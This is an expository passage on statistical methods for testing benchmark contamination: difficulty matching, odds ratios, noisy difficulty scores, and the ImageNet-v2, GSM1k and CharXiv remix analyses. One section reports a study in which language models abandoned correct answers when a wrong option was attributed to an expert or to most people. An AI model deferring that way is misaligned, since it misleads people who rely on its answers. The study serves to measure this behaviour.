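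The errors from straight-line regression can be large even when the groups overlap. Rubin tabulates how much of the original bias such a regression removes when the true relationship is curved. In one case, the groups' averages are only a quarter of a standard deviation apart, but one group has twice the variance of the other. With a moderate curve, the regression removes 62% or 298% of the bias, depending on which way the curve bends. Removing 298% leaves a bias almost twice as large as the original, in the opposite direction. When the variances are equal, the regression removes between 100% and 108% of the bias, even for groups a full standard deviation apart.

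Stuart recommends combining matching with regression by running a regression within each bin to correct for the small remaining differences in difficulty. Ten flagged items are probably too few for these regressions.

### Which items the result describes

The 11.7-point gap applies to the flagged items because it is weighted by that group's mix of difficulties. It estimates how much the leak raised the model's pass rate on those 60 items, provided that nothing else distinguishes the two groups. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect on the treated.

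Evaluators can instead weight the gaps by the difficulty mix of the whole test, which has 150 easy, 120 medium and 230 hard items. The average gap is then $0.30(5)+0.24(20)+0.46(30)=20.1$ points, which estimates how much a leak of the entire test would raise the pass rate. This estimate is much less certain, with an interval of about 4 to 36 points, because the hard bin gets almost half the weight but has only ten flagged items. Both averages are correct, but they estimate different effects, so evaluators should say which one they are reporting.

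If some bins have no controls, it may be impossible to answer even the first question fully. For example, if the test had no unflagged hard items, the evaluators would have to drop the ten flagged hard ones. The matched gap would then be 8 points, but it would cover only the other 50 flagged items and exclude those on which memorization helped most.

Some researchers report an odds ratio instead of a difference in percentage points. The usual method for combining bins is the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959:

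$$\text{OR}_{\text{MH}} = \frac{\sum_j a_j d_j / N_j}{\sum_j b_j c_j / N_j}$$

In bin $j$, $a_j$ flagged items are correct and $b_j$ are wrong, $c_j$ unflagged items are correct and $d_j$ are wrong, and $N_j$ is the total number of items. The example gives

$$\frac{\frac{38\times 11}{150}+\frac{8\times 44}{120}+\frac{5\times 176}{230}}{\frac{2\times 99}{150}+\frac{2\times 66}{120}+\frac{5\times 44}{230}}=\frac{9.55}{3.38}=2.8$$

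so the odds of a correct answer are about 2.8 times as high for a flagged item as for an unflagged one in the same bin. Without any matching, the odds ratio is 6.3.

The formula assumes that the true odds ratio is the same in every bin. If it is, the combined ratio applies to any mix of difficulties. The ratios in the example are 2.1 for easy items, 2.7 for medium and 4.0 for hard. The bins are too small to rule out a common value, but if the true ratios differ, 2.8 is an average that doesn't describe any particular set of items. The same odds ratio also corresponds to different gaps in pass rate at different difficulties. A ratio of 2.8 raises a 90% pass rate by about 6 points and a 20% pass rate by about 21.

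An odds ratio calculated from combined bins can fall outside the range of the ratios in the individual bins, even with correct arithmetic. Here, the combined pass rates are 85% for the flagged items and 73.3% for the reweighted controls, which give an odds ratio of 2.06, lower than the ratio in any of the three bins. Stuart advises combining the proportions first when the result should describe a population. Differences in percentage points don't have this problem, so they are usually the better choice for a matched gap.

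### How many bins to use

Items in a wide bin still differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the 220 unflagged hard items have a pass rate of 30% and the other half 10%, for an average of 20%. If eight of the ten flagged hard items are as difficult as the first half and two are as difficult as the second, the model should pass 26% of them without having memorized any. The bin then shows a 6-point gap between flagged and unflagged items that comes only from difficulty.

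When the outcome changes in a straight line with difficulty, *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) shows that the remaining bias is the weighted average of the biases inside the bins. For the matched gap, that means

$$\text{remaining bias} = \beta \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,(\bar{x}_j^{\text{flagged}}-\bar{x}_j^{\text{unflagged}})$$

where $\beta$ is the change in pass rate per unit of difficulty and the $\bar{x}_j$ are the average difficulty scores of the two groups in bin $j$. Evaluators can check the part in brackets before they look at any outcome.

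Narrower bins reduce these differences. Cattaneo and Farrell (2011) show that a comparison within small enough cells is fair if no unmeasured difference separates the groups. But narrower bins hold fewer items. A bin with one flagged item has a flagged pass rate of either 0% or 100%, and a flagged item in a bin without controls is excluded from the comparison. Matching on several variables at once makes this shortage much worse. Stuart cites a 1947 study that started with groups of 671 and 523 people and found only 23 pairs that matched exactly on six variables.

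The usual compromise is five bins with roughly equal numbers of items. It goes back to a 1968 paper in which Cochran compared death rates among cigarette smokers, pipe and cigar smokers, and nonsmokers after grouping them by age. According to Stuart, Cochran calculated that five groups remove at least 90% of the bias due to a single continuous variable.

Such a figure can be calculated by assuming that difficulty scores follow a normal distribution, that the pass rate falls linearly with difficulty, and that the two groups' average difficulties differ only slightly. Under these assumptions, the share of the bias that equal-sized bins remove is the share of the variance in difficulty that lies between bins rather than within them.

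| Number of equal-sized bins | Share of bias removed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 96% |

Evaluations often don't meet these conditions. Pass rates tend to follow an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, and the groups may be far apart, as they are in the 500-item example. The 90% figure also applies only to the variable the researchers binned, so bias from a poor difficulty score can remain. *The performance of different propensity score methods for estimating marginal hazard ratios* gives the figure for linear effects such as a difference in proportions, so it may not hold for an odds ratio.

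If difficulty alone produces a raw gap of 25.8 points and five bins remove 90% of it, 2.6 points are still left. A matched gap of two or three points would then be weak evidence of memorization, no matter how many items the test had.

Stuart gives 5 to 10 bins as the current convention and suggests that 10 to 20 may suit larger samples. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* cites advice to repeat the analysis with different numbers of bins. If the gap keeps shrinking as the bins get narrower, differences in difficulty within the bins probably explain part of it.

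Evaluators may also want to match items on features such as length or subject. They can combine these features into a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that an item with those features belongs to the study group, and then sort the items into bins by that score. Rubin and Rosenbaum (2012), in *Reducing Bias in Observational Studies Using Subclassification on the Propensity Score*, balanced 74 characteristics of heart patients with only five bins. As they point out, the method controls only for differences the researchers have measured.

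### Deference to wrong answers, a study from September 2026

A model that gives up a correct answer because somebody claims an expert disagreed could mislead the people who rely on it. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, measured how often this happens with 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B each question twice, first on its own and then with an added sentence attributing a particular wrong option to a source, such as "A subject expert chose option X." The deference rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model changed to the named wrong option, excluding invalid responses.

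The rate was 41.1% when the prompt attributed the wrong answer to an expert and 12.5% when the prompt attributed it to most people who had seen the question. Both conditions used the same questions and wrong options, so this comparison needs no matching on difficulty.

The comparison between languages needs difficulty matching. The English questions came from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and the others from IndicMMLU-Pro, and the two sets were not translations of each other. Without any added sentence, the models answered 62% of the English questions correctly and 48% of the Indic ones, so difficulty alone could produce a higher Indic deference rate.

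In an appendix, Ravikiran and Vohra compared the two benchmarks within three levels of difficulty. They used leave-one-model-out scoring, which rates a question's difficulty for each model by how the other three models answered it without the added sentence. A question was easy if all three answered correctly, medium if one or two did, and hard if none did.

| Stratum | English deference rate (95% interval) | Indic deference rate (95% interval) | Gap (points) |
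|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6.6% (5.0–8.3) | 16.1% (14.5–17.8) | 9.5 |
| Medium | – | – | 9.6 |
| Hard | 27.8% (13.9–41.7) | 44.8% (38.9–50.8) | 17.1 |

Deference was much more common on hard questions than on easy ones in both benchmarks, so a raw comparison would have been misleading. But the Indic rate was higher in every stratum, so the difference in measured difficulty does not explain the whole gap. The appendix doesn't combine the strata into one matched gap, and the paper doesn't give the number of answers in each stratum. Any weighted average of the three gaps would lie between 9.5 and 17.1 points.

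The measure of difficulty was coarse because three reference models can give a question only four different scores, and the strata merge two of them. Which questions were hard also varied from model to model, with only moderate correlations (0.40 to 0.52) between pairs. Within the easy stratum, the Indic questions may therefore still have been harder than the English ones.

Some of the correct answers in the hard stratum were also probably lucky guesses, because it includes only questions that the tested model got right and all three others got wrong. A model might abandon such guesses easily. Ravikiran and Vohra treat the results as descriptive and do not claim that language caused the difference, since the benchmarks also differ in subjects, answer options and how their questions were translated.

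### Same items, and scores by difficulty

Running two models on the same items also keeps difficulty the same, but it compares models instead of groups of items. If one model beats another by 10 points on the flagged items, it may have memorized them or it may be better. Evaluators could check whether its lead is smaller on the unflagged items, but they would still have to match the two groups on difficulty, because the size of a lead can depend on difficulty. Two good models may both solve nearly every easy item, while one is far ahead on the hard items.

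A matched comparison requires more than reporting scores by difficulty. Kordi and colleagues showed that accuracy fell across ten difficulty bins, but they looked at one set of items, with no second group to compare. If a report lists pass rates by difficulty for two groups, readers can compare the groups within each bin. To calculate a matched gap, they also need the number of study items in each bin.

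## What goes wrong when difficulty is measured with noise

Matching assumes that two items with the same difficulty score are equally hard. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses two piles of coins to show how this assumption can fail. Every coin in one pile has two heads, and every coin in the other is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and "matches" the piles by keeping only the fair coins that land heads all ten times, about one in 1,024. These coins now have the same record as the two-headed ones. But if someone flips them all ten more times, the fair coins will average five heads and the two-headed coins ten.

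Difficulty scores have the same problem when they come from only a few *readings*, such as one person's judgement of an item or one model's attempt at it. Even if each reading is unbiased, the items that reach a given score by luck differ between pools.

### Equal scores from unequal pools

Suppose a reference model solves some items 80% of the time and others 40% of the time. Pool A has 800 of the easier items and 200 of the harder ones, and pool B has the reverse. The evaluators let the model attempt each item five times, then match the items it solved exactly three times.

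| | Easier items solved 3 times out of 5 | Harder items solved 3 times out of 5 | Average true pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 164 | 46 | 71% |
| Pool B | 41 | 184 | 47% |

All of these items have a measured pass rate of 60%, but the ones from pool A are actually 24 percentage points easier than the others. Five attempts give only a rough estimate of an item's difficulty, and the rest of its pool provides further evidence. The item's true pass rate is probably closer to the pool's average than its measured rate is, an effect statisticians call regression toward the mean.

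Matching on noisy difficulty scores tends to remove only part of the difference in difficulty between the two groups. If the flagged items in a contamination test come from an easier pool, they will still be easier than their matched controls, and evaluators may mistake the remaining gap for memorization. Adding items or narrowing the bins does not help, because neither makes an individual difficulty score more accurate. If both pools have the same mix of difficulties, the errors cancel on average.

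### How ImageNet-v2 matched new pictures to old ones

Researchers had compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for almost ten years. They had reused the same test pictures so often that their classifiers might have become tuned to them. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

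The researchers collected candidate pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and controlled for difficulty with *selection frequency*, the share of workers who selected a picture as an example of a given class. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw a grid of 48 pictures and the name of a class, such as "goldfish", and selected the pictures that showed it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and every grid included some original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could estimate selection frequencies for both sets.

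They then drew ten new pictures for each of the 1,000 classes, matching the original pictures' selection frequencies in bins 0.2 wide. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that bin. The match appeared good, with an average selection frequency of 0.73 for the new pictures and 0.71 for the old ones. If anything, the new test should have been slightly easier.

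Although Recht and colleagues tried to match the original process, accuracy was 11.7 points lower on the new pictures on average, according to Engstrom and colleagues. The best classifier that Recht and colleagues tested dropped from 83% to 72%. They doubted that tuning to the old pictures explained the drop, because the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed and the better ones lost less accuracy. Their leading explanation was that the new pictures were slightly harder.

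They also built two easier versions of the test from the same candidates, which showed how much selection frequency matters.

| Version of ImageNet-v2 | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from original (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Only pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most-selected pictures in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

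Between the first two versions, selection frequency rises by 0.12 and accuracy rises by 8.6 points, so even a small hidden mismatch could explain much of the drop.

### How much of the source pool gets through

ImageNet's builders had already filtered the original pictures to remove those that most workers did not recognize, while the new candidates were unfiltered search results. Each picture had only about ten readings, so some poor candidates would have got good scores by luck.

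Engstrom and colleagues calculated the size of this effect in a simplified model. Let $s$ be a picture's true selection frequency, the share of workers who would select it if the number of workers were unlimited. In the source pool, $s$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with an average of $a/(a+b)$. In the target set, the parameters are $a+1$ and $b$. The target curve is the source curve multiplied by $s$ and rescaled, so accepting each candidate with a probability proportional to $s$ would match the target distribution exactly.

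The researchers cannot see $s$. They see only that $k$ of $n$ workers selected the picture. To make the observed scores match, they have to accept candidates with a probability proportional to $k+a$. A picture with true frequency $s$ gets $ns$ selections on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to

$$ns + a$$

The $ns$ part favours good pictures exactly as a perfect match would. The $a$ part is the same for every picture, so it lets in a random sample of the source pool. Since $s$ averages $a/(a+b)$ in the source pool, the two parts contribute in the ratio $na/(a+b)$ to $a$, which is the same as $n$ to $a+b$. The result is a mixture:

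$$\text{matched set} = \frac{n}{n+a+b}\,(\text{target}) + \frac{a+b}{n+a+b}\,(\text{source pool})$$

With $a=b=2$ and ten readings, the target and source pool have weights of 10 and 4, so the matched set is 71% target and 29% source pool. With a perfect match, a picture with a true frequency of 0.8 would be four times as likely to be selected as one with a frequency of 0.2. Because of the source pool's share, it is only two and a half times as likely.

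The average true frequency in this example is 50% in the source pool and 60% in the target. The matched set averages 57.1%, so 2.9 points of the original 10-point difference remain.

| Readings per item | Share of matched set from source pool | Difference left (of 10 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 29% | 2.9 |
| 40 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.4 |

The size of the source pool is not in the formula, so collecting more candidates would not reduce the bias. The exact percentages depend on the Beta distributions, which Engstrom and colleagues chose for simplicity, but they used a more flexible model for the real data.

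### The remeasurement of ImageNet-v2

Engstrom and colleagues showed the old and new pictures together, each to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. The new pictures' average had been about 2 points higher in the first measurement but was now 4.5 points lower.

Both averages were well above the original 71% and 73%, probably because the new study paid workers more, required a record of accepted work and put more genuine examples in each grid. These changes are unlikely to explain why the two sets switched order, since workers did not know which set a picture came from. The researchers also found the bias in the original data. When they matched pictures using five readings each and measured the result with the remaining readings, the new set's average fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Matching with five readings instead of ten also increased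 the accuracy gap from about 12 points to 14, as the mixture formula predicts.

They then estimated how far accuracy would have fallen if the true selection frequencies had matched. They tried three methods:

- Reweighting the new pictures so that their 40-reading scores had the same distribution as the old pictures' scores reduced the gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. This still treats a noisy score as the true one, so it corrects too little.
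- A jackknife correction reduced the gap to 4.6 points. It repeats the calculation with one reading left out at a time, then uses the change to estimate the result with unlimited readings.
- A statistical model of the true frequencies and the random error in the readings gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

By the last estimate, the mismatch in selection frequency explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The correction also weakens one argument that the models had not overfit to the old test. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test had come with about 1.13 points on the new one. Overfitting should have made later gains carry over less well. The corrected figure is 1.01, plus or minus 0.09, so the data no longer show that gains were larger on the new test.

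The other 3.6 points could come from overfitting or a real difference between the pictures, but measurement may also explain part of them. Some workers select pictures more readily than others, and the model doesn't account for this. Workers may also have used somewhat different standards when ImageNet was first built. If so, the old pictures had to meet both sets of standards, while the new ones had to meet only the later set.

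### Replies to the reanalysis

Later researchers seem to have accepted the statistics. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) repeats the corrected figure without disputing it. Researchers also kept using the matched version of ImageNet-v2, which is the default in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020).

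The main counterargument comes from *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), whose authors include all four from the original ImageNet-v2 paper. Five trained human labellers were equally accurate on both sets, while every model did worse on the new one. Even if lower selection frequencies explain most of the drop, a classifier as robust as a trained person should not have lost accuracy.

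This is a reasonable criticism of the classifiers, but it doesn't show that the match was good. Trained labellers may recognize pictures that casual workers miss, and those may be the ones classifiers get wrong. The human result suggests the new pictures are no harder for experts, but the reanalysis shows that the two sets differed on the measure Recht and colleagues had tried to match.

### Difficulty from a few attempts by a language model

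Evaluators often estimate an item's difficulty by having a language model attempt it a few times, and they may treat items the model never solves as too hard for it. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice with four small open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model attempted 1,000 GSM8K problems and 1,000 MATH problems six times each, with the usual random variation between attempts. The models failed all six attempts on 5.1–8.3% of the GSM8K problems and 28.7–43.5% of the MATH problems.

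The researchers then gave each model six more runs in which it always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) instead of sampling randomly. In five of them, the researchers first overwrote part of the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, for instance with zeros or random numbers. At least one of these runs solved 10.3–22.9% of the previously unsolved problems, depending on the model and dataset. The run without overwriting solved at most 5.9% of them.

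Zhou and colleagues call this a blind spot of sampling, but they do not claim that the recovered problems are easy or that the unaltered model would solve them. An overwritten model is arguably a different system. The percentages have no confidence intervals, and some of the counts are small, such as 8 problems out of 58.

Sampling noise probably explains part of the result. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, 51 problems were unsolved after six ordinary attempts, and the six special runs solved 10 of them. But according to the paper's appendix, just two more ordinary attempts solved 9 of the 51. On MATH, two more ordinary attempts by the same model solved 21 of its 291 unsolved problems, while the six special runs solved 30. Zhou and colleagues point out that each additional attempt solves fewer new problems, but they did not test 50 or 100 attempts.

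### Why the hardest bin is the least reliable

With six attempts per item, the hardest bin contains every item that the model failed six times. A model that solves an item 20% of the time will fail all six attempts 26% of the time. That chance rises to 53% at a true pass rate of 10% and 74% at 5%. The bin therefore mixes impossible items with hard but solvable ones, in proportions that depend on the pool of items.

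Suppose the study group and the control group each have 200 difficult items. In the study group, 150 have a true pass rate of 20% and 50 are impossible. In the control group, 50 have a true pass rate of 20% and 150 are impossible. A reference model attempts each item six times, and the tested model has the same ability and has memorized nothing.

| | Items with a 20% pass rate left in the hardest bin | Impossible items in the bin | Tested model's pass rate in the bin |
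|---|---|---|---|
| Study group | 39 | 50 | 8.8% |
| Control group | 13 | 150 | 1.6% |

The tested model's pass rate is more than five times as high in the study group as in the control group, although every item has the same difficulty score. Evaluators looking for rare successes on very hard items could easily mistake this gap for evidence of memorization.

With 30 attempts per item, almost no items with a 20% pass rate would remain unsolved. But an item with a 1% pass rate would still go unsolved 74% of the time, so evaluators need hundreds of attempts to distinguish items a model very rarely solves from items it can't solve.

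Sampling settings also affect which items end up in the bin. Zhou and colleagues repeated one test at a lower temperature, which makes a model's attempts vary less. At the lower temperature, Qwen-2.5-3B left 8.2% of GSM8K problems unsolved after four attempts, compared with 6.7% at the usual temperature. Evaluators should therefore use the same settings for both groups.

When difficulty is estimated from reference models' answers, each answer is one measurement, so a leaderboard with thousands of models leaves little random error. The study of deference to wrong answers had only three measurements per question, which is another reason its Indic questions may still have been harder than its English ones after matching.

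### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to take more readings. In the simplified model, going from 10 readings to 24 cuts the source pool's share of the matched set from 29% to 14%. Engstrom and colleagues paid workers 20 to 23 cents per grid. With one grid for each of the 1,000 classes and 40 workers per grid, that comes to roughly $8,000–9,200 before any platform fees, and it covers only the pictures already in the two test sets. For a language model, 40 attempts per item cost almost seven times as much as six, which may be too expensive for long tasks. The readings also need to be independent. In the original ImageNet-v2 data, 5.6% of the annotations came from workers who had judged the same picture more than once.

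Evaluators can also take fresh readings after they have chosen the matched items. These readings weren't used in the selection, so their average is an unbiased estimate of each group's difficulty. Ten fresh attempts at each of 60 flagged items and 60 controls would take 1,200 attempts. If the averages differ, the evaluators know that the match failed, but they can't repair it by dropping the items with the worst fresh scores, because that would select on luck again. Evaluators could instead hold back half of the existing readings for this check, which requires no new attempts but makes the match worse. With five readings for matching instead of ten, the source pool's share in the simplified model rises to 44%.

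Separate readings can also bring the pools closer before matching. Engstrom and colleagues kept only the candidates that at least two of four held-out workers had selected, then matched the rest using five other readings. Classifiers scored about 3 points higher on the resulting set than on one drawn from the unfiltered pool, although the two sets' average selection frequencies, as measured for matching, were within 0.2 points. Filtering uses up readings and discards candidates, and some bias will remain unless the filtered pool is the same as the target.

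If more readings are too expensive, evaluators can model the measurement error. They estimate the spread of true difficulty in each pool, then move each item's score toward its own pool's average. In the Beta example, a picture that seven of ten workers selected has an expected true frequency of 64% if it comes from the source pool and 67% if it comes from the target. If the assumed distributions are right, matching on these adjusted scores makes the groups' average difficulties equal, but one group may still have more very easy and very hard items.

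The correction needs enough items to estimate each pool's distribution, and 60 flagged items may be too few. The result also depends on the correction method. On the same ImageNet-v2 data, the jackknife left 4.6 points unexplained and the full model left 3.6. Evaluators who use a correction should report the matched gap with and without it.

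## New test sets built to match an old one

ImageNet-v2 is an early example of a design that evaluators now also use for language models. They write new items as hard as those in a public benchmark, keep them private, and run the same model on both sets. The old items are the study group and the new ones are the control group. If the model does worse on the new items, the evaluators conclude that it memorized the old ones or that its developers tuned it to the old test's items or conventions (overfitting).

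This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

1. The model has never seen the new items.
2. A model that had seen neither set would have the same pass rate on both.
3. The prompts and the grading do not favour either set.
4. The gap is too large to be due to chance.
5. If the evaluators blame memorization in particular, the model's advantage came from the old items themselves and not from practice on similar material.

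Equal scores on the old and new tests rule out memorization only if the model also had room to gain from it. A model that would solve 95% of the items anyway can gain at most 5 points from having seen them.

### GSM1k, a copy of a school maths test

GSM8K dates from 2021, and by June 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to find out whether leaked problems explained part of such scores. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid about $180,000 to the people who wrote, solved and checked the problems.

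Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took the same number. Writers were not allowed to use language models. The researchers requested problems of each step count in the same proportions as in GSM8K. They estimated the steps by counting the calculator marks in GSM8K's published solutions, which they acknowledge is a rough measure of difficulty. As with ImageNet-v2, a rough measure can leave a hidden mismatch in difficulty.

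A second group then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. This left 1,419 of the 2,108 original problems, and a quality audit reduced the set to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than those in GSM8K, and models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers dropped another 170 problems to make the answer sizes match. Discarding problems on which two people disagreed may have removed some hard problems, which would make GSM1k easier.

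Zhang and colleagues checked the match in three ways. First, 19 annotators tried to find the odd one out in groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

Fourteen annotators also tried to solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests that the new set is slightly easier, if anything. But individual results varied by about one problem. If the two averages are independent, the difference of 0.29 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.5 to 1.0. The results are therefore also consistent with people solving a tenth fewer of the new problems in the same time.

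The last check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K. Each scored about the same on GSM8K and GSM1k, but they solved hardly any of the problems, so even a large difference in difficulty might not have shown up. The largest version of GPT-2 scored 0.9% on GSM8K and 0.7% on GSM1k.

### Which models lost accuracy

The researchers tested 63 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Their standard prompt began with five worked examples from GSM8K's training set, whichever test set the question came from. They repeated the test with examples from elsewhere.

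| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap (points) | Gap with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
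| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

(Rounding makes some gaps differ by 0.1 from the scores beside them.)

The gaps were most consistent in the Phi and Mistral families, where almost every model did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading models of the time, including the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 models, showed little or no drop. Even models with large gaps could solve new problems. For example, Phi-2 got just over half of GSM1k right.

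With sets of this size, the gap between a model's scores on the two sets has a standard error of about 2 points if the model scores near 50%, and 1.2 points if it scores near 90%. By the usual two-tailed test, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k. The paper describes its test as two-tailed, but its p-values fit a one-tailed test, which makes borderline gaps look more significant. For Yi-34B-Chat, it lists a p-value of 0.030, but a two-tailed test gives 0.060.

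Only 5 of those 17 models also had a significant gap with the other prompt. A single model's gap is therefore weak evidence, because it depends on the choice of prompt, which has nothing to do with the model's training data. The pattern across the Phi family held up better. The average gap for its six models fell from 3.8 to 2.3 points, but five of the six still did better on GSM8K.

Grading can also distort a gap. The automatic grader marked correct answers as wrong if they were not in the expected format. This is probably why DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the other prompt. Its gap changed from −3.1 to 6.4 points. When people extracted the answers by hand for some of the models, the main findings did not change much.

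### Was the new set simply harder?

Some models with similar GSM8K scores lost very different amounts on GSM1k, whereas a test set that was harder for every model should have lowered their scores by about the same amount. Phi-2 and Llama-2-70B scored within 1.4 points of each other on GSM8K, but Phi-2 lost 6.3 points on the new set and Llama-2-70B lost 0.8. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo also had similar GSM8K scores and very different gaps. In both pairs, most of the difference remained with the other prompt. These comparisons are better evidence than the check with GPT-2 because these models solve enough problems for a difference to show.

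Comparing models with equal scores rules out a general difference in difficulty, but GSM1k could still be harder for some models because of how they were built or trained. For example, Llama-2-70B has more than 25 times as many parameters as Phi-2, and a small model might have more trouble with unfamiliar wording even if it had memorized nothing.

The leading models showed no gap, but their training data may still have included GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations: the developers filtered the data more carefully, or the models had seen GSM8K but could solve new problems just as well. They lean towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have filtered the data carefully for only its largest model.

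### The link with memorized text

If memorization causes the gap, models with larger gaps should assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues calculated the average log-probability per character that each model gives to GSM8K's test problems. In their analysis section, they report a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03) between this average and the gap, but their abstract gives 0.36 as Spearman's r², which would mean a correlation of 0.6. A correlation of 0.36, which would make r² about 0.13, fits better with the Kendall's tau of 0.29 that they also report as a measure of rank agreement.

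Several models don't fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B gave GSM8K the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, but their gaps were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd gave GSM8K a fairly low probability but had one of the largest gaps. Its developers trained it with a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on the reasoning behind GSM8K's answers but not the problems. The Llemma models gave GSM8K high probabilities but had almost no gap. Their training data is public and contains a very small number of GSM8K examples.

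The researchers conclude that leaked test problems are probably not the whole explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen the version of a model that did best on GSM8K. A high probability for GSM8K text may not indicate memorization, since the model may just be good at predicting school maths text. Subtracting the probability it gives to GSM1k would help separate the two.

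### Learning the style of a test

A developer can train a model on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K without including any test items. The model may then do better on GSM8K than on school maths in general. Because GSM1k copies GSM8K's style, this training should raise scores on both, and a gap appears only where the two styles differ. This kind of overfitting is therefore harder to detect with a new test set that closely imitates the old one.

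*Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies the ways test material can affect a score, uses the term "distributional" contamination for cases where the items are new but their pattern is so common in training data that a model can get the answer without the intended reasoning. Models that do well on newly written word problems often fail when someone changes the names or numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. A model with no gap between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores could still have this weakness.

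### A proposed audit of the match

As a further check, Braun proposed in August 2026 that an analyst train a classifier to distinguish GSM8K problems from GSM1k problems. The classifier would use features of the text, such as length, punctuation, the share of digits and short runs of characters, along with the probabilities that an independent model assigns to the text. It would not use anything that the tested model computes in its later layers. If the classifier were right about 50% of the time, the two sets would be indistinguishable on those features. If it did much better, the analyst could see which features differed between the sets, and every comparison of scores between them would need a caveat.

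Braun plans this audit for later work but has not carried it out. He has applied the same kind of classifier to other pairs of sets. It scored 85.5–85.6% on WikiMIA, whose two sets come from different periods, and 49.0–52.1% on training and validation texts from the Pile, a large public collection of training data. The method can therefore detect an obvious mismatch, but it is not yet known whether GSM1k would pass.

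*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) ran a smaller test of this kind on 50 published GSM1k questions and found a small but statistically significant difference from GSM8K. Those questions may not represent the final set, because an early version of the GSM1k paper mistakenly included some from an unfinished draft of the test set.

Even a completed audit would not establish whether the sets are equally hard, because sets with different vocabulary can be equally difficult, and a misleading detail can make one of two similar-looking problems harder. The most direct test would use models that are good at arithmetic and were provably not trained on GSM8K.

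### The CharXiv remix, April 2026

Evaluators can also change the original items instead of writing new ones. Anthropic did this for CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a report on a model's tests that the developer publishes with the model. Anthropic had filtered the benchmark's images out of the training data, but a text search showed that most of the question-answer pairs remained.

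Anthropic's staff rewrote a subset of the benchmark by hand, changing either the question or the image so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest series in a chart might become one about the second-lowest. A model that had memorized the old answer would get the new question wrong.

Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on this 100-item "remix" than on the corresponding originals. The card gives the scores in a chart. *Section 6*, an outside summary of the card, reports Mythos Preview's scores as 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the remix. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to contribute meaningfully to Mythos Preview's performance on CharXiv.

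The result does count against a very large effect, but 100 items cannot rule out a moderate one. If a model's results on an original and its variant were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.832\times0.168}{100}+\frac{0.851\times0.149}{100}}=0.052$$

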